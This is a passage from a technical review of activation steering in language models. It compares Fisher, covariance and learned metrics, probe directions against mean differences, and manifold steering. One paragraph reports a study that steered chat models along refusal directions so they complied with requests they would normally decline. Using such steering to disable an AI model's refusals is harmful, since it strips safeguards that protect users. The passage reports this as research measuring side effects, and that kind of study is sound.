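where w sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the sum with its factor of ½ is just F̄_t u_t. Let B be the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix and V the size of the vocabulary. Entesari and colleagues prove that F̄_t u_t differs from the true gradient of the KL divergence by at most

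3B³‖u_t‖² + √V B³‖u_t‖ Σ_(τ<t) ‖u_τ‖ + B³ Σ_(τ>t) ‖u_τ‖²

The three terms bound the errors from ignoring how u_t changes its own Fisher metric, averaging over the original model's text, and dropping the indirect part. Every term contains a product of two steering lengths, while the gradient is proportional to a single steering length. The approximation is therefore accurate for small enough vectors, even though it ignores the effect on later text.

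The vectors in the experiments were not small. In one test with responses of up to 512 tokens, their combined final length was about 340, or roughly 15 per position if they were all equally long. The length of F̄_t u_t is at most B²‖u_t‖. For vectors of length 15, even the first error term is below this bound only if B is less than about 0.02, which is implausibly small for a matrix with tens of thousands of rows. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is local, and the evidence for the method at practical strengths comes from the experiments.

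They tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. On 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, a separate model scored the responses, and on 120 programming problems the reward was the share of tests the code passed. Every method could generate the same number of responses per prompt, and the main measure was the highest reward among them. The baselines were Best-of-N, which samples from the unsteered model and keeps the best response, and AISP, which searches for steering vectors by random sampling.

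MISVO had the highest average reward outright in five of seven combinations of model and task. With Llama-3-8B, it tied with Best-of-N at 73.3% on programming and scored below AISP on preferences, 10.80 to 11.07. The gains over Best-of-N were mostly modest, such as 9.56 against 9.10 on preferences for Gemma3-4B.

The comparison that bears most directly on the metric used 100 preference prompts and LFM2.5-1.2B. Entesari and colleagues kept the optimisation and changed the penalty. They measured the divergence on responses from the original model and added it up over each response:

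| Penalty | Best reward | Length of steering vectors | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Fisher (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| None | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Sampled KL divergence | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Euclidean | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the divergence. It also did better on both measures than a direct penalty on the KL divergence. The comparison with the Euclidean penalty is much less informative, because that penalty allowed the model to change very little. A weaker one would have allowed more change and perhaps a higher reward. Because the Fisher and Euclidean results match on neither reward nor divergence, we can't tell whether the Fisher penalty chose better directions or was just less strict. Best-of-N, which doesn't steer, scored 8.89 on the same prompts.

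MISVO's search also still uses the Euclidean metric, because gradient ascent follows the plain gradient of the reward. The Fisher penalty limits movement in directions that strongly change the output, but it has almost no effect in flat directions, where movement depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The settings for LFM2.5-1.2B are a learning rate of 0.1 and 16 steps. If the reward gradient stays constant, stopping after 16 steps has roughly the same effect as damping with α = 1/(0.1 × 16), or about 0.6.

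## Metrics built from the spread of activations

The pullback metric requires derivatives of the model, and it changes from prompt to prompt. The covariance matrix Σ of the activations takes much less computation, because one can compute it once from a sample of text. Some researchers use M = Σ as the metric, which assigns greater length to steps along directions in which activations vary a lot, while others use M = Σ⁻¹, which does the same for directions in which activations hardly vary.

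### One matrix, two opposite metrics

The constrained-minimum rule turns a probe q into a step along M⁻¹q. This is Σ⁻¹q for M = Σ, and Σq for M = Σ⁻¹. Suppose that Σ = diag(9, 1), so activations have a standard deviation of 3 along the first entry and 1 along the second, and that q = (1, 1). For a change of 1 in the probe's score, the rule gives:

| Metric M | Direction M⁻¹q | Displacement d | Cost dᵀΣd | Cost dᵀΣ⁻¹d |
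|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ | (1/9, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| identity | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.50 | 0.28 |
| Σ⁻¹ | (9, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 7.30 | 0.10 |

The directions (1/9, 1) and (9, 1) are about 77 degrees apart. If Σ is the right metric and we use Σ⁻¹, or the other way round, the step's squared length under the right metric is 8.1 times the minimum. For the Euclidean step it is 2.8 times the minimum in both cases, so in this example ignoring the covariance is better than using it the wrong way round.

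The argument for M = Σ is that activations vary along a direction because the model represents something there. If many features share the direction, a step along it changes all of them. The argument for M = Σ⁻¹ is that the later layers learned to process the activations that normally occur. Length under this metric is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a displacement in standard deviations. A step of many standard deviations moves the activation outside the range the later layers were trained on.

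Both arguments need a further assumption, because Σ describes where activations lie, not how the later layers respond to them. M = Σ approximates the pullback metric only if the later layers respond most strongly to changes along the directions in which activations vary most, and M = Σ⁻¹ does so only if they respond most strongly along the directions in which activations vary least. A real model may meet neither condition, since it could be sensitive to some high-variance directions and insensitive to others.

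There is some evidence that unusual activations cause problems. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model, trained on activations, that moves steered activations back toward natural ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gave a better trade-off between concept strength and fluency than steering alone, as scored by another language model. The result supports the concern about unusual activations more than it supports the Mahalanobis metric, because a diffusion model can learn a region of any shape, whereas Σ⁻¹ can only describe an ellipsoid.

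*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses a mean difference as the steering direction and the Mahalanobis distance to decide whether a steered activation is still typical. It measures distances in a reduced space of principal components and sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the distances. The paper's reason for avoiding Euclidean distance is that activations should vary less along the concept's direction than along others, so a step of the same size is more unusual there.

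M = Σ⁻¹ also transforms as a metric should under a change of coordinates, so it gives the same intervention in all coordinates, but M = Σ can give different ones. If we double the first entry of every activation, a step along that entry doubles and the variance quadruples, so the step's squared length under M = Σ becomes 16 times as large. (The covariance of the vocabulary vectors avoids this problem because those vectors act as probes.) In the residual stream, the architecture allows only rotations and reflections, which don't change the intervention under either metric.

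Cain proposes whitening as a canonical choice of coordinates for this reason. Whitening amounts to choosing the Mahalanobis metric. In the digit-recognition network, the eigenvalues of the covariance ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening made them all equal to 1. The metric still depends on the data used to compute the covariance, and distances under it needn't match the effect on the output.

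### COAST and collateral damage

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, take the view that high-variance directions are costly. Let h be an activation scaled to length 1, x the steered activation, and f the direction of a feature other than the target. Steering changes the alignment with f by fᵀ(x − h). They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all such features:

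E[(fᵀ(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀΣ_f(x − h), with Σ_f = E[ffᵀ]

COAST looks for the steered activation x that does the least damage while keeping length 1 and having a chosen inner product c with the target direction t. If Σ_f is a multiple of the identity, the metric is Euclidean and COAST reduces to Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates h straight toward t until the inner product reaches c.

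Nobody can list all the features of a model, so Σ_f needs a substitute. Nguyen and colleagues consider using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of learned feature directions, and weighting each direction by its average squared coefficient. This requires a good autoencoder for every model and layer, and it ignores which features tend to occur together. They instead use the second-moment matrix E[hhᵀ], which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text. If activations are sums of features, this matrix includes both the features' own contributions and the cross terms between them.

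The matrix equals Σ + μμᵀ rather than the covariance Σ, because it is computed without subtracting the average activation μ. It therefore penalizes steps along μ even if activations hardly vary in that direction.

The substitution also mixes up probes and displacements, because f is a probe in the definition of damage but a displacement in the sum that rebuilds an activation. Replacing one with the other is safe only if the model reads and writes each feature along the same direction. COAST also edits activations just after layer normalisation. Rescaling the entries there, and adjusting the weights that read them to compensate, leaves the unsteered model unchanged but generally changes what COAST does.

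Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on refusal by steering four chat models to comply with requests they would normally decline. The target directions were mean differences between these requests and harmless ones. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. At equal steering success, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with adding the vector. COAST's steering success was also up to 30 points higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

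These comparisons don't isolate the metric, because the methods also differ in whether they preserve length and in which rotations they allow. The comparison with Slerp does isolate it. Both methods use the same target alignment, which Nguyen and colleagues scale down for tokens that have little to do with the target. Averaged over a range of steering strengths, the results were:

| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
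|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The largest difference in accuracy is 0.33 points, or about two questions in 600. Steering success improved by two points on one model and changed by less than one point on the others. Slerp achieves nearly all of COAST's advantage over plain addition, so most of that advantage comes from rotating the activation rather than from the metric.

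Nguyen and colleagues argue that COAST should do at least as well as Slerp because it generalises Slerp, and they suggest that the exceptions come from the size of the optimisation step. But their theorem guarantees only the least collateral damage as measured by the matrix, not higher accuracy.

The experiments also apply only a small part of the correction. COAST starts from the Slerp solution and takes a single gradient step of size 0.3, after scaling the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. Without the constraints, this step would remove 60% of the displacement along the top eigenvector, but only 0.6% along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller. The result can therefore stay close to Slerp even when the full solution is far from it.

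In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether collateral damage predicts a loss of accuracy. They steered Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths, with plain addition and with COAST, and compared the average damage with accuracy. The correlation was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Almost any measure of step size would produce this result, whether or not it is a good proxy. If plain addition moves an activation by sv, the collateral damage is s²vᵀΣv. Replacing Σ with the identity gives s²vᵀv, which differs only by a constant factor, so the two measures have exactly the same correlation with accuracy across strengths of plain addition. Only the COAST results and the gap between the two methods could be evidence for one metric over the other. Nguyen and colleagues report no control for strength. A more informative test would compare steps of equal Euclidean length that differ in collateral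 damage.

### The mean difference as a converted probe

COAST uses a mean difference as its target direction t, but also uses t as a probe in the constraint on tᵀx. The covariance matrix also connects these two roles.

Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ_W the covariance within the two classes, averaged in proportion to their size. The Fisher discriminant is the probe

w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

Fisher's linear discriminant is the linear score with the largest squared difference between the class averages relative to the variance within the classes. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data.

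Suppose Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ_W = diag(9, 1). The discriminant is (1/9, 1), which gives the first entry little weight because that entry varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Used as a probe, the discriminant has a ratio of squared difference to variance of 1.11, compared with 0.40 for the mean difference. But the concept changes both entries equally, so turning a typical negative example into a typical positive one still requires raising both by 1.

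Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance gives back the mean difference, since Σ_W w = Δμ. The same works with the covariance Σ of all the examples together. If π is the share of positive examples, Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and so

Σw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

The factor in brackets is a scalar, so the direction is again Δμ. Multiplying a probe by the covariance is the same as using M = Σ⁻¹ in the constrained-minimum rule, so converting the discriminant probe under the Mahalanobis metric gives the mean difference.

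For the discriminant probe, the Euclidean choice is to add the weights w directly, so it is misleading to call the mean difference Δμ the Euclidean choice. Comparing w with Δμ as steering vectors compares the Euclidean and Mahalanobis metrics for the same probe.

Without the constraint on length, COAST's full correction would minimise dᵀΣd for a fixed tᵀd, which gives a step along Σ⁻¹t. If t is the mean difference and Σ comes from the same examples, this is the direction of the Fisher discriminant. COAST's matrix comes from general web text, so the match is only approximate, but taking M = Σ and treating the mean difference as a probe still moves the intervention closer to the discriminant direction.

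### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker compared steering vectors all the way from one of these directions to the other. Their family of directions is

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

scaled to length 1. A small λ makes full use of the covariance, and a large λ gives the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry within the classes, because τ is about 0.01 in one of their models and several thousand in another. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ_W has no inverse and the family doesn't reach the exact discriminant. As λ goes to zero, it reaches the part of Δμ that lies outside the variation seen within the classes.

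The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each steered at a layer a little before the middle. The two main concepts were:

- **Truthfulness.** The probe read true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one.
- **Sentiment.** The probe read 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones, after the start of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

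Sadeghi and Becker set the budget for KL divergence on neutral text to the divergence that the mean difference causes when its length is 10% of the activation's (1% for Gemma). This budget was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, so the interventions are small.

Probing worked best near λ = τ, where a randomly chosen positive example scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 96% to 98% of the time. The mean difference managed only 60% to 89%. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, in all six combinations of model and concept. In the table, steering effects are relative to the mean difference at the same side effect, and "matched" refers to a control in which the probe and the intervention used the same kind of text:

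| Concept and model | Best probing (λ/τ) | Best steering (λ/τ) | Effect at λ = τ | Same, matched | Effect of best λ | Same, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
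| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half, so the effects in the last two columns aren't inflated by choosing a direction that did well by chance.

For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering vector, with 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect in the main experiment. No direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference. The largest gain was 9.6%, just short of the 10% threshold set in advance. Li and colleagues' unmatched comparison left open whether the mean difference steers better than a probe at equal disturbance. Here it does, although the models and the place of the intervention are different.

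The sentiment results differed from the earlier ones mainly when the probe and the steering prompt used different text. The probe was given up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. In this setup, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better. When the probe was given the steering prompt itself, the effect of the direction at λ = τ fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect. The gain from intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

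Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where the best intermediate direction had 1.87 times the effect of the mean difference. This is mostly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt. How much an intermediate direction helps therefore depends a lot on the details of the experiment.

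The gap between the best probing and best steering directions is much more stable, and it remained in all six matched experiments. Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the main experiment at ten depths in each model, with fewer values of λ, and found steering shifted toward the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference doesn't steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the ranges of the best probing and best steering directions didn't overlap. The result also held when they rotated the activation instead of adding a vector, in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to reach the budget. When they raised or lowered the budget by a factor of four, the best steering direction stayed at 3τ or above.

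### What the experiment implies about the metric

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the steering results with a simple model in which only the part of a step along Δμ changes the behaviour. The effect of w_λ is then its cosine with Δμ multiplied by the strength the budget allows. This prediction correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 across the family. At λ = τ the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a step just 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as for the mean difference, too little to make up for the lower cosine.

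Those lengths also help compare the two uses of covariance. For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so a unit step along the probe caused about half as much divergence on neutral text as a unit step along the mean difference. Because the probe avoids high-variance directions, M = Σ predicts that it will have smaller side effects than the mean difference, while M = Σ⁻¹ predicts larger ones. Measured by divergence on neutral text, the side effects match the order M = Σ predicts.

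But it seems to exaggerate the differences. If behaviour responds only to the component along Δμ, the best step under a cost metric G is G⁻¹Δμ. In the main experiment, the best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, so within this family the real cost behaved like Σ_W plus a much larger multiple of the identity, which is close to Euclidean. COAST's full correction would then go too far toward the discriminant.

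The step Δμ can come from different pairs of probe and metric. It is the Euclidean conversion of Δμ as a probe, and also the Mahalanobis conversion of the Fisher discriminant. So when the mean difference steers well, that doesn't show that the Mahalanobis metric is wrong. Comparing steering vectors can show which step works better, but not which pair of probe and metric is right when both give the same step.

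The simple model also has exceptions. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, the direction at λ = 100τ had 1.29 and 1.51 times the effect of the mean difference, while the model predicted 1.12 and 1.19, so the direction's component orthogonal to Δμ must also have steered. In Gemma, the predictions were too low for nearly every direction. Gemma's mean difference steers even though it barely separates the classes (60% for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment, where chance is 50%). The poor separation suggests that much of its length is unrelated to the concept.

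The gap between the mean difference and the probe was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 trivia questions and steered them toward answering "I don't know". On questions where a model's wrong answers were inconsistent, steering with the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering with the probe raised them by 32, 28 and 18. Only LLaMA showed a clear difference, so the best probe isn't always a bad steering vector.

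The difference between probes and displacements matters more when one moves a direction between models. Suppose a linear map T, fitted on neutral text, predicts model B's activations from model A's. A displacement d becomes Td, but a probe has to be multiplied by the transpose of the map from B back to A. Across the three models and two main concepts, mean differences steered better under the displacement rule than under the probe rule in all 12 cases. Mean differences moved from Gemma with the displacement rule kept 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences, while those moved with the probe rule had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

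When each was transferred with the right rule, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance accuracy and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about the concepts.

### Spurious correlations and confounds

So far the covariance has served to convert a finished probe, but it also influences which probe training finds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study probes that rely on a feature which merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In whitened coordinates, where v_k is the weight on the k-th eigenvector of the covariance and λ_k its eigenvalue, logistic regression's usual penalty on the length of its weights is

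‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k²/λ_k

If the activation covariance has eigenvalues of 9 and 1, the penalty for relying on the first direction is a ninth of the penalty for relying equally on the second. This biases the probe toward high-variance features, whether or not they are the right ones. Whitening the activations before training makes the penalty the same for every direction.

In their theoretical example, one feature determines the label, and a second, spurious feature agrees with it 90% of the time but has five times the scale. At the noise levels used in their simulation, their formula for a probe trained on whitened data gives a weight of about 0.97 to the correct feature and 0.004 to the spurious one.

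They then tested whitening on trained networks. On Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds despite misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising each entry, which leaves the correlations between entries in place. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the difference wasn't significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the misleading feature there, negation words, may not have high variance. Whitening removes the advantage of high-variance features, so it helps only if the misleading feature has that advantage.

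These were classification tests, so they don't show whether the new probes steer better. Someone who trains a probe on whitened activations and then steers in the same coordinates has already fixed the metric. Adding the whitened weights v in those coordinates moves the original activation by Σ^(1/2)v, which equals Σw, the Mahalanobis conversion. Whitening with the within-class covariance also makes the Fisher discriminant and the mean difference the same vector.

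That conversion can bring a confound back. Suppose most of the positive examples happen to be about sport. The discriminant may give sport little weight, but multiplying it by the covariance returns the mean difference, which includes the full shift toward sport. Steering with the mean difference would push the model toward sport as well as the concept.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by building steering vectors for ten concepts, once from balanced training examples and once from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed examples, its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.85. Its score fell by 46% on AxBench, a steering benchmark that combines the strength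 of the concept with fluency and relevance to the prompt.

Their remedy is to compute the covariance of each concept's activations around the common centre, subtract a multiple of the other concepts' average covariance, and keep the leading eigenvectors of the result. They then remove the part of the steering vector that lies outside the span of these eigenvectors. This amounts to an infinite penalty on directions in which many concepts vary, which is similar to setting M = Σ, but it keeps the directions in which the target concept varies more than the others.

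With the skewed examples, the filtered vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic, and its score fell by 12% instead of 46%. In ordinary tests on three models, filtering raised the AxBench score by 75% to 151% over the plain mean difference, with each method at its best strength. On Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of that gain came from tuning the filter for each concept, since fixed settings gave 0.70. Xenos and colleagues also measured their vectors from the centre of all the concepts, and this change alone improved on the plain mean difference.

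## Curved paths through activation space

A metric with one fixed matrix M can change which direction is best, but the shortest path between two given activations is a straight line under any such M, including the identity and the covariance. This is because whitening with M turns length under the metric into ordinary length and keeps straight lines straight. The shortest path can curve only if the metric varies with position in activation space.

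### When the shortest path bends

A position-dependent metric assigns a matrix G(h) to each activation h. The length of a path π that starts at π(0) and ends at π(1) is then

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

A geodesic is the path between two points for which this length is smallest.

The days of the week are the standard example. When Llama 3.1 8B works out which day comes four days after Monday, its average activations for the seven possible answers lie in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1. From Monday to Thursday, the straight line has length 1.95 and the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday has length 2.69. The middle of the straight line is not close to any day. Its distances to the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, while neighbouring days are only 0.87 apart. The arc becomes the geodesic if the metric multiplies the length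 of steps off the circle by more than 1.38 relative to steps along it.

A concept's activations can follow a curve even if a linear probe reads the concept perfectly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the example of a helix, with activations (t, cos t, sin t). A probe reads t exactly from the first entry. But the displacement from t = 0 to t = π is (π, −2, 0), and the displacement from t = π to t = 2π is (π, 2, 0). Starting at t = 0 and adding the first displacement twice brings the probe's output to 2π but ends at (2π, −3, 0), four units from (2π, 1, 0), the point on the helix where t = 2π.

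The remedy is a steering vector that depends on position. For text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) learns a curve γ and an encoder e that estimates how far along the curve an activation lies. The displacement for strength α is

γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

If the curve is straight, this is the same vector everywhere, as in ordinary steering.

### Manifold steering

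*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fits such curves to activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The activations are taken at layer 28 of 32, on the last token of simple questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages.

The activation curve is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, fitted through average activations. Each point is the average over all questions with the same right answer, using 64 principal components, so weekdays give one point per day. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages, so fitting it requires knowing both the right answers and the shape of the concept.

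The behaviour curve comes from the model's predictions. For weekdays, each prediction has eight entries, one per day and one for all other tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues again average the predictions that share a correct answer, then take the square root of each probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this puts every averaged prediction on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two points on the sphere, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance between the predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues then fit a spline that stays on this sphere.

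They then compared distances between activations with distances along the behaviour curve. The correlations were:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curve does better every time, but some of this agreement comes from how length along a curve is measured. Unlike a straight-line distance, the length from C to M along either curve is a sum of ten steps. If the steps are roughly equal, both lengths grow with the number of letters in between. They would probably correlate strongly even if both curves were fitted to the letters in an arbitrary order.

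The interventions are better evidence. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved in 50 steps from one average activation to the other, once along the curve and once in a straight line. They inserted each point into the model on 16 questions and averaged the predictions. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the unrelated tokens together sometimes had more probability than any single day.

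The circle alone doesn't explain the jump, since the middle of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is still closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to any other day. Confident predictions may explain it. Suppose the model gives the right day 88%, the days next to it 3% each, those two steps away 2% each and the rest 1% each. Halfway from Monday to Thursday in the final vector λ, the prediction is the rescaled geometric mean of the two, which gives Monday and Thursday 32% each and Tuesday and Wednesday only 8% each. The most likely day therefore switches directly from Monday to Thursday. This calculation is exact only at the final layer, a few layers after the intervention, but it shows that a jump can occur without anything strange happening inside the model.

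To put a number on how natural a path is, Wurgaft and colleagues measure how far each steered prediction p lies from the closest point q on the behaviour curve, using

−ln Σ_i √(p_i q_i)

and add this up along the path. They call the total an energy, and lower is more natural:

| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |

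The curve's energy is lower by a factor of 2.8 on average. However, the straight-line method replaces the whole activation, while manifold steering replaces only the 64 principal components and keeps the rest from the original question. This difference probably doesn't explain the curve's lower energy. The weekday task has only 49 questions, so its activations vary in at most 48 dimensions, and 64 components capture all of that variation. The same is true of the letter task, which has 48 questions. In these two tasks, the part of the activation outside the components should be the same under both methods, yet the curve's advantage is about as large as in the other two.

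A more basic limitation is that the energy doesn't measure whether steering succeeds. A path that stayed at Monday would score close to zero. In this experiment both paths end at the same average activation, so they should have nearly the same effect at full strength, and the choice between them matters when steering stops partway.

The same approach works in more than one dimension. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of words in which each word was a neighbour of the last on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, then fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one of the surface's coordinates moved the predictions across the grid in one direction with little change in the other, while steering along a straight line again made the predictions jump.

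### Three geometries

Wurgaft and colleagues describe their methods as geodesics under three metrics:

- The flat metric is G = I, and its geodesics are straight lines.
- The density metric is G(h) = I/(αe^(−E(h)) + β), where e^(−E(h)) is large where activations are common. Steps are cheap there and expensive elsewhere.
- The pullback metric is G(h) = JᵀgJ + εI, where J is the Jacobian of the map from activations to predictions, g is a metric on predictions, and ε is a small amount of damping.

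At any one activation, the density metric is a multiple of the identity, so the length of a small step of fixed Euclidean size depends on the activation but not on the step's direction, whereas under a fixed covariance matrix it depends only on the direction. The density metric is more an interpretation of manifold steering than a part of it, because the experiments follow the spline directly and don't compute geodesics from a density.

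If g comes from the Hellinger distance, the pullback metric is a constant multiple of the pullback Fisher metric, computed over the concept's tokens plus one entry for everything else. This metric alone doesn't make the shortest path follow the fitted behaviour curve. The shortest path on the sphere of predictions from a confident "Monday" to a confident "Thursday" goes through mixtures of the two and gives Tuesday very little probability. The path goes through Tuesday only if the predictions are required to stay on the curve.

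Wurgaft and colleagues impose this requirement by picking a path along the behaviour curve and searching for activations that produce it, starting from a straight line. The paths they found resembled the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The search covered only the first 32 principal components, which may have improved the match. In another experiment, they used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley and varied how strictly its predictions had to stay on the behaviour curve. Without the requirement, the recovered path left the activation curve.

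So the activation curve matches a change in the output that passes through the answers in between. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Intermediate ages make sense when changing a model's estimate of someone's age from 30 to 50, but when replacing "Monday" with "Thursday", any probability that goes to "Tuesday" is an off-target change. Dual steering treats a direct transfer from cat images to dog images as a success, while here the corresponding jump from Monday to Thursday counts as a failure.

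### Learning the metric from predictions

Manifold steering requires labelled answers and a known order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train an encoder, a small neural network, so that the straight-line distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions. If J is the encoder's Jacobian, the learned metric is JᵀJ + εI. They then place 50 points between two activations and adjust them until the path is as short as possible under this metric. The method still needs a list of the relevant tokens, such as the seven days, but it doesn't need the correct answer to any question.

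They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and the same four tasks, with these results:

| Measure and path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned metric | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final target probability, straight line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
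| Final target probability, learned metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

Of the methods compared, the learned metric gave the most natural paths for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages. In every task, it gave the target answer more probability than the other methods did. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the other methods look natural on the larger tasks mainly because they barely change the model's output, the weakness of the energy measure noted above.

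The straight line and the spline nearly tie here, which seems to contradict the 2.8-fold advantage that Wurgaft and colleagues found. Both methods now replace only 64 principal components, computed from more than a thousand prompts per task. For weekdays, the prompts include 21 phrasings of each question, so 64 components may no longer capture all the variation. Steering within these components mostly failed. On weekdays, a day was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the points along either path, so the near tie there is weak evidence about curvature. On letters, where a letter was the most likely token at about 80% of the points, the spline's energy was 11% lower than the straight line's.

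The learned metric's advantage is also hard to interpret, because this method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation. Oozeer and colleagues have not compared it with a straight line that does the same, though they list this as a next step. On weekdays, they checked the learned metric against the exact pullback metric, which took about three minutes of computation per path instead of 30 seconds. The two paths differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between their ends. This shows that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric in that task, but the paths would also be this close if both stayed near the straight line.

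### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) applies curved steering to behavioural traits. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components among products of an activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. At each generated token, the method computes the activation's coordinates in this new space, adds a fixed vector pointing from one class's average to the other's, and maps the result approximately back to activation space. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates missed. The same step in the new coordinates therefore produces a different displacement for each activation.

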